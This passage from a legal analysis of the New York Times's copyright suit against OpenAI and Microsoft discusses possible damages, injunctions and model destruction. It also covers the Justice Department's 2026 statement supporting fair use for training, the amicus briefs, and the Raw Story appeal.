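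Judge Stein could also treat older and newer articles differently. Two-thirds of The Times's works date from before 1981. If he allowed one award per issue for those and one per article for the rest, the minimum in the illustration would be about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it for the newer articles. This may be the most sensible reading of the Second Circuit's cases, though a court would have to decide where to divide the two groups and how to treat articles that appeared in print and online on the same day.

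A very large total could raise a constitutional objection. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that statutory damages violate due process if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense". OpenAI could argue that billions of dollars would be disproportionate because the articles are old and almost nobody read them through ChatGPT. The publishers could answer that the total is large only because the companies copied so many works.

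### Actual losses and profits

If The Times chose actual damages instead, it would have to prove lost sales or license fees. It could also seek profits connected to the infringement, and the companies would then have to show how much of those profits came from other sources.

The New York Times argues that its articles were unusually valuable as training data. It cites a December 2023 ranking, based on links from other sites, that placed its website 42nd in the world. The only text-based sites above it were Wikipedia, WordPress and Medium. The Times also says page visits to Bing rose 15.8% in the roughly six weeks after Microsoft added a chatbot.

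These figures show that The Times's website was prominent and that the chatbot was popular, but they do not connect the two. Most people who tried Bing's chatbot were probably not looking for something it had learned only from Times articles. The publishers' own argument that the models did not need news to generalize also makes it harder to attribute much of the profit to news. Statutory damages avoid this problem, which is another reason the dispute over articles and issues is important.

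### What an injunction would require

The Times also wants a permanent injunction. Winning on infringement would not automatically entitle it to one. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent case whose test the Second Circuit also applies to copyright, a plaintiff must show that:

- it has suffered irreparable harm;
- money would not be an adequate remedy;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favors an injunction;
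- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Times's agreement with Amazon makes it harder to argue that money would be an inadequate remedy, because it shows that the newspaper will accept payment for training and for the display of excerpts. The Times could answer that choosing its partners and setting limits on them is part of what it sells. OpenAI would cite its billion users when arguing about hardship and the public interest.

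The Times has faced this question as a defendant. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that The Times and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases. The publishers had warned that a ruling against them would leave gaps in the historical record. The Court replied that an injunction did not have to follow and that the two sides could agree on a license and payment. OpenAI could make nearly the same argument.

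A narrow injunction is therefore more likely than a broad one. Judge Stein could order the companies to block answers that repeat articles, stop fetching pages from publishers that object, or leave the publishers' works out of future training. The companies could do each of these without shutting down a product.

### What an order to destroy models would require

The Times still wants the court to order models and training sets that contain its works destroyed. Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act lets a court order this as part of a final judgment, so The Times would first have to win its infringement claim. If training is fair use, the training copies are lawful and there is little the court could order destroyed.

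The section covers unlawful copies and the objects used to make them, such as printing plates and film negatives. So even if the court rejects The Times's argument that a model is a copy, the newspaper could argue that a model is a kind of printing plate because it can produce copies.

The printing-plate comparison is partly apt for articles that a model can repeat at length. But a plate exists to print one work, while people use the models mostly for things other than reproducing articles, and the publishers' tests drew text from only a small share of their articles. Under Section 503(b), a court "may" order destruction "or other reasonable disposition", so Judge Stein could require stronger filters or a retrained model instead. He would have good reason to prefer that if the infringing text is a tiny part of what the model holds.

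Destroying the models at issue in these cases would also achieve less now than in 2023, because OpenAI has since replaced them. To have OpenAI's current models destroyed, the publishers would have to prove that those models also contain or reproduce their articles.

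## The Justice Department's statement and the state of the case

### The case on September 1, 2026

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on Tuesday, September 1, 2026. The Times had filed its third amended complaint eleven days earlier, the publishers' sanctions motion was pending, and the two sides would ask for summary judgment on September 4. Judge Stein had not ruled on fair use, and no federal appeals court would rule on fair use in AI training until the Third Circuit decided *Ross* four weeks later.

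Some accounts misdate the filing. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) dates it to September 4, the day of the summary judgment motions. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* gives the correct date and adds that news agencies made the document public on September 2.

The department took its position before either side had filed its summary judgment evidence. It relied mainly on the allegations in The Times's complaint, and cited a slide from June 2025 as its source for OpenAI's safeguards against copying. It called outputs that reconstruct articles a "tiny sliver" of the total but gave no figure. The counts from the ChatGPT logs, which support that description, appeared in OpenAI's motion three days later.

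### How the government takes part without joining the suit

The department filed its statement under 28 U.S.C. § 517, which lets it send a lawyer to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending suit. The law professor Matthew Sag describes such a statement as basically the government's version of an amicus brief, a filing in which an outsider advises the court. Unlike other outsiders, the government does not need the judge's permission to file, and the statute sets no deadline.

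The Justice Department's filing did not make the government a party to the case. The government has no claim of its own and cannot appeal if Judge Stein disagrees with it. He doesn't have to follow the department's view, though he may adopt any reasoning that persuades him. For simplicity, the department wrote only about The Times and OpenAI, but it said its legal arguments apply similarly to everyone in the litigation, including the book authors.

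### National security and competition

The department begins with national security. It quotes a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. Officials can use AI to analyze intelligence, improve weapons and recommend battlefield targets. Foreign adversaries want the same tools, and the department argues that slowing American developers with copyright rules would help rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American copyrights.

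National security is not one of the four fair use factors, so this argument can influence the decision only indirectly, as a public benefit of the technology. Congress has also provided for the government's own needs in 28 U.S.C. § 1498. If a contractor copies a work for the government and with its consent, the copyright owner must seek compensation from the government and cannot sue the contractor. The department said in a footnote that it was not claiming that this section covered OpenAI's copying.

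The department's other main concern is competition between AI developers. It argues that if developers had to pay for training text, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to. Most of the money, it says, would go to publishers with large archives, and the fees would be "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". The department also says AI helps small publications compete with large ones. For example, a writer who cannot pay a photographer can generate an illustration. It also mentions an independent writer, a former physics teacher, who used an LLM to challenge The Times's reporting on how much water data centers use.

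The point about small developers is reasonable. Amazon reportedly pays The Times alone at least $20 million a year, and a startup could not sign many agreements of that size. But the defendants are OpenAI and Microsoft, which can afford licenses and already pay some publishers. The contrast between old and independent media also does not fit the plaintiffs well, because they include the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting and the owners of hundreds of local papers.

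### Training as a use of its own

The department's legal argument starts from the statement in *Warhol* that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The department divides the making of a chatbot into three stages (acquiring text, training on it and producing output) and addresses only training.

It finds support for judging each use separately in two precedents that both sides cite. In the Betamax case, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs at home but said selling the recordings might be different. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit considered the search tool, the snippets and the libraries' downloads separately, although it approved all three.

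When training is considered on its own, the first fair use factor is fairly easy for OpenAI, and the department argues it much as the company does. The department calls training "extraordinarily transformative", a phrase that Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) highlights. It also quotes both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* with approval on this factor.

In a footnote, the department says the second and third fair use factors are unlikely to affect the result much. It considers copying entire articles acceptable because training does not show them to anyone.

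In the department's view, a chatbot's output should not affect any part of the analysis of training. If Judge Stein agreed, neither the long passages in Exhibit J nor evidence that readers had abandoned newspapers for chatbots would count against the legality of training. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, written for the law firm's clients, says the approach would "materially narrow" claims about training.

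The department also separates training from outputs when it discusses remedies. It argues that a few outputs that reconstruct articles could not justify an order stopping the models' output in general, let alone their training. It cites *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need for complete relief. That precedent would help OpenAI if The Times asked the court to destroy its models. It would help much less against statutory damages, because Congress set those amounts and *CASA* did not concern damages.

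### The comparison with *Google v. Oracle*

The department's main Supreme Court example of copying for a new product is *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned. The lines were mostly names and categories that programmers used to call ready-made functions. Google wrote its own code to carry out those functions but kept the familiar names, which let Java programmers write for Android without learning a new system.

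The Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying was fair use, even though Google had copied the lines of code exactly. The department reasons that if copying code to help programmers create new software is transformative, then so is copying text to teach a model that helps people write. It also relies on the Court's statement that judges may weigh the public benefits of copying against the money a copyright owner is likely to lose. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that the public benefits are large.

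The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief, with good reason, that *Oracle* is distinguishable. The Court stressed that the code Google copied was further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, and a news feature is much closer to that core. Google took only 0.4% of the Java code at issue, whereas OpenAI copied articles in full.

The reasons for the copying also differ. Google needed those particular lines because programmers had already learned them, whereas the publishers say OpenAI had no such need for their articles. *Oracle* therefore helps OpenAI more on public benefits than on its reason for copying the articles.

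### Market dilution and Joan Didion

On the fourth factor, the department argues that market harm counts only if the copying gives the public a significant substitute for the author's own expression, and that a training copy gives the public nothing. It adds that even an output that competes with an article causes no relevant harm unless it is substantially similar to the article's protected parts.

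This directly attacks the dilution theory that Judge Chhabria set out in *Kadrey*. The department objects that he adopted the theory without briefing from the parties, that no earlier case had been decided on it, and that he merged training and output into one continuous use. It also argues that copyright in a work does not extend to its genre, and quotes an appeals court's remark that no poet can own the sonnet or the limerick. For part of this argument, it relies on a 2026 article by Edward Lee, the law professor who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

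The department uses the writer Joan Didion to show where Judge Chhabria's reasoning might lead. As a teenager, Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories "to learn how the sentences worked", and she later called him the greatest influence on her writing. According to the department, *Kadrey* would have made her liable to Hemingway every time she published something, because her books competed with his.

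The Didion example overstates what *Kadrey* would require. Under Judge Chhabria's reasoning, the possible infringement is the copying done to learn, so Didion could have been liable for typing out Hemingway's stories, but not for each book she wrote later. A court would very likely excuse the typing, because one teenager's practice could not affect Hemingway's sales. Judge Chhabria was concerned about scale, which is also why he rejected Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren.

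The argument about similarity is stronger because it follows the Google Books decision. But courts normally require substantial similarity when deciding whether a new work infringes an earlier one. The copying at issue in training is exact, so the publishers can answer that they have already shown similarity and that the fourth fair use factor concerns the consequences of the copying.

### The Copyright Office's view

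In a footnote, the department addresses the Copyright Office's report, which supported the dilution theory. It attributes the theory to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, and describes her as "currently challenging her removal". President Trump fired the Register, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025, and she sued to keep her job.

In the footnote, the department criticizes the report's "threadbare reasoning" and says the report does not deserve deference. The department cites *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means and not to defer to an agency merely because the wording is unclear.

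*Loper Bright* limits the department's influence in the same way. Judge Stein can find its statement or the Copyright Office's report persuasive, but he does not have to defer to either. The Copyright Office specializes in copyright and studied the question at length before publishing its report, while the department wrote its statement for one lawsuit. The news plaintiffs have complained to Judge Stein that the department ignored the Copyright Office, and they are largely right. The department rejected the report in a few sentences and gave little attention to its reasoning.

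### What the department left open

The statement is narrower than its support for OpenAI might suggest. It leaves at least four questions in these suits to the court:

- whether a particular answer from ChatGPT or Copilot infringes, which the department says courts can assess case by case;
- whether OpenAI acquired its training texts lawfully, including the paywalled articles and the New York Times Annotated Corpus;
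- whether live retrieval is fair use;
- whether OpenAI unlawfully removed copyright management information.

The department comes closest to discussing live retrieval in a footnote about licensing. It notes there that publishers can sell developers "specialized access" to current, paywalled and other content whether or not training is fair use, and that some have done so. Sag makes a similar point about OpenAI's news deals. But such sales also suggest that fresh news has its own price, and the publishers can use that to argue against live retrieval.

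The department expressly takes no position on whether a licensing system for training would be financially or logistically feasible, but it says that requiring paid licenses would at least hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, has called the argument muddled, according to Fischer and Flynn's *Scoop: DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise* (2026). The department's two positions are compatible, since fees could do damage even if companies could afford them. But the amount of damage depends on the size of the fees, and the department offers no estimate.

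### Whether training can be separated from output

Most of the department's argument depends on treating training separately from what the chatbot later shows users. The publishers reject that separation in their October opposition, as summarized by PayAuthors. They treat training as a step towards delivering news to readers, so in their view the court should judge the copying by the finished product.

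*Warhol* and the Google Books decision support looking at each use separately. But the Second Circuit considered what the public received when it judged Google's scans, and its approval depended on the limits Google had placed on the snippets. The department itself quotes the court's remark that the amount of text made accessible to the public matters more than the amount copied. A court has to look at a chatbot's output to measure how much text it makes accessible.

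The department also counts the benefits of a model's output but excludes the harms. It credits training with helping people write stories, compose songs and make scientific discoveries, but training copies yield those benefits only when someone uses the finished model. If Judge Stein counts them in favor of training, there seems little reason to ignore the harm when a reader stops paying for a newspaper because the same model repeats its articles.

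*Ross* creates a further difficulty, because the company lost even though its users never saw the headnotes. If the only question were whether the training copies themselves reached the public, Ross should have won on the fourth factor. The department did not discuss the case. The appeals court ruled after the department filed, but the trial judge had reached the same result in February 2025. The department also did not discuss *Texaco* or *TVEyes*, two decisions against fair use that bind Judge Stein.

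Sag broadly agrees with the department and says much of its argument follows a principle that he and others have defended for more than a decade. In his own October 29 brief, however, he measures transformation by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. He also accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may sometimes count as market harm, although he rejects dilution.

His approach is easier to defend than a complete separation. It would probably give OpenAI the same result on training, because very little copied text appears in the logs of ordinary use. But it would let a court rule against a developer whose model regularly reproduced its training texts, whereas the department's approach would treat that developer's training as just as lawful as OpenAI's.

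Judge Stein could consider training and output together and still accept the government's position on dilution, which is that competition from dissimilar articles does not count as harm under copyright law.

Judging each use separately could also hurt OpenAI, because it could not then defend live retrieval by citing the transformative purpose of training. It would have to justify fetching a newly published article by what ChatGPT does with that article.

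### The surprise at the Copyright Office

Two and a half weeks after the filing, Fischer and Flynn reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that it had surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which both advise the government on copyright. Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond to Axios.

A statement of interest is supposed to give the position of the whole government. The lack of consultation weakens the case that this one does, but it does not make the legal reasoning worse. Fischer and Flynn also noted that no career antitrust lawyers had signed alongside the senior officials. Their absence matters mainly for the claims about competition and oligopoly, which antitrust lawyers would have been best placed to check. It matters less for the rest of the statement, because this is a copyright case and the signers included the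 head of the Civil Division, Brett Shumate.

In November, seven House Democrats prepared a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche. According to Fischer's *Scoop: Democrats probe DOJ's role in OpenAI copyright fight* (2026), they were "alarmed" that the department had not consulted the two agencies. They asked the department to provide its drafts by the end of the month, along with the names of any outside companies that had supplied legal analysis or briefing material. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine circulated the letter, which had no Republican support as of November 17.

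The lawmakers also asked why the department had stepped in, since the Trump administration's March 2026 policy supported leaving the fair use question to the courts. The department cites the same policy for its view that training does not violate copyright law. A government can hold an opinion and still expect judges to decide, but filing a brief is an attempt to influence their decision. The letter contained no evidence that an AI company had shaped the statement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will make it easier for them to demand documents.

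OpenAI welcomed the government's support. On October 30, it published excerpts from 20 filings that back fair use, ending with the government's, and accused The Times of seeking "an undeserved payday", Rijo reported.

### The 56 outside briefs

The court had received 52 outside briefs by the October 30 deadline. Albanese, who edits the trade publication Publishing Perspectives and read them all, counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight for neither side. On November 6, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56. His approval only puts the briefs before him, and the totals are better evidence of how well each side organized its allies than of which side is right.

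Hendrix lists the main filers. The table gives a selection.

| Position | Organizations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| For the publishers and authors | News/Media Alliance, ProPublica, Association of American Publishers, the record industry's RIAA, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, PEN America | Filmmaker Ken Burns, economist Joseph Stiglitz, former Google news executive Jim Albrecht |
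| For OpenAI and Microsoft | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, American Library Association, Authors Alliance, NetChoice, AI companies Midjourney and Runway, Khosla Ventures | Writer Kevin Kelly, former Senator Rick Santorum, former Representative Rick Boucher |
| For neither side | Wikimedia Foundation, Institute for Intellectual Property and Social Justice | Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag; venture capitalist Michael Moritz |

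Three current members of the House, the Democrats Jamie Raskin, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, were also among the filers.

OpenAI's supporters outside the technology industry include the libraries and Authors Alliance, a group of writers. The American Council of the Blind also joined their brief with technology trade groups. Albrecht, who used to work on news at Google, supports the publishers. Many of the filers have money at stake. Midjourney and Runway train their own models, and Khosla Ventures has invested in OpenAI. On the publishers' side, the Association of American Publishers filed jointly with the Copyright Clearance Center, the agency that sells licenses for The Times.

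The publishers' association and the Clearance Center address the question that the Justice Department left open. They describe licensing as practical and commercially reasonable, and argue that too broad a reading of fair use would end up "replacing negotiated exchange with uncompensated use". The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA also argue that licensing for AI training is workable. Their brief, which the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined, does not argue for a particular result, but Hendrix points out that its argument favors the plaintiffs.

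These briefs are useful evidence that large rights holders want to sell licenses, but weaker evidence that a developer could license text from millions of small websites, which is the harder problem.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agrees with OpenAI that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but its brief argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. OpenAI defends both practices, while the publishers challenge both. Wikimedia's position shows how the government's rule of judging each use separately could lead to a split decision. OpenAI left the brief out of its 20 excerpts, although it included Sag's, which also supports neither side.

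Sag's "indirect expressive substitution" is a different compromise. When a court judges training, the department would exclude all harm from output, while Judge Chhabria would count harm from a flood of dissimilar works. Sag would allow some indirect harm to count, but only if it concerns expression rather than competition in general. The publishers could use this approach for reviews and columns, which readers value partly for the writing. They would still need evidence that chatbots had replaced such articles.

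### The wait for a hearing

In March 2026, Judge Stein agreed to the parties' request to move the deadline for the last summary judgment replies from October 16 to November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | The Justice Department files its statement of interest |
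| September 4 | OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each ask for summary judgment |
| September 29 | The Third Circuit rules against the AI developer in *Ross* |
| October 23 | The two sides file their oppositions |
| October 30 | Deadline for outside briefs |
| November 6 | Replies are due, and Judge Stein approves 56 outside briefs |
| December 4 | The Second Circuit revives Raw Story's suit |

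In October, Judge Stein also removed from the evidence a study whose author had found signs that AI-generated books were displacing books by people. Albanese reports that OpenAI accused the author of failing to disclose a funding conflict, which the author denies, and that the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to remove the study. The study concerned books, so the newspapers have not lost evidence about their own market. But the authors in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked evidence about their market, and the plaintiffs here can no longer use this study to provide it.

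On November 24, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced that briefing in the authors' suit was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing before deciding. OpenAI had asked for oral argument in the news cases. As of early December, the court had not announced a hearing date or ruled on fair use. The sanctions motion also appeared undecided.

### Raw Story's appeal

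In the most recent ruling, on December 4, the Second Circuit Court of Appeals set aside the dismissal of Raw Story's suit over removed copyright management information, as Raw Story (2026) reported on its own site. Judge McMahon had held in 2024 that the publisher suffered no concrete injury.

The Second Circuit disagreed because OpenAI allegedly removed the information by extracting the text from web pages, which involved copying the articles without permission. Courts have long treated unauthorized copying as a harm. The Second Circuit sent the case back and instructed the lower court to let Raw Story amend its complaint.

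The decision binds every federal trial judge in New York and settles the disagreement over standing between Judge McMahon and Judges Rakoff and Stein. OpenAI will now find it much harder to end the other publishers' claims by arguing that they suffered no injury. But the court decided only that Raw Story's allegations were plausible. It did not decide whether OpenAI intended to remove the notices or had reason to know that this would help infringement, and OpenAI is asking Judge Stein for summary judgment on those points.
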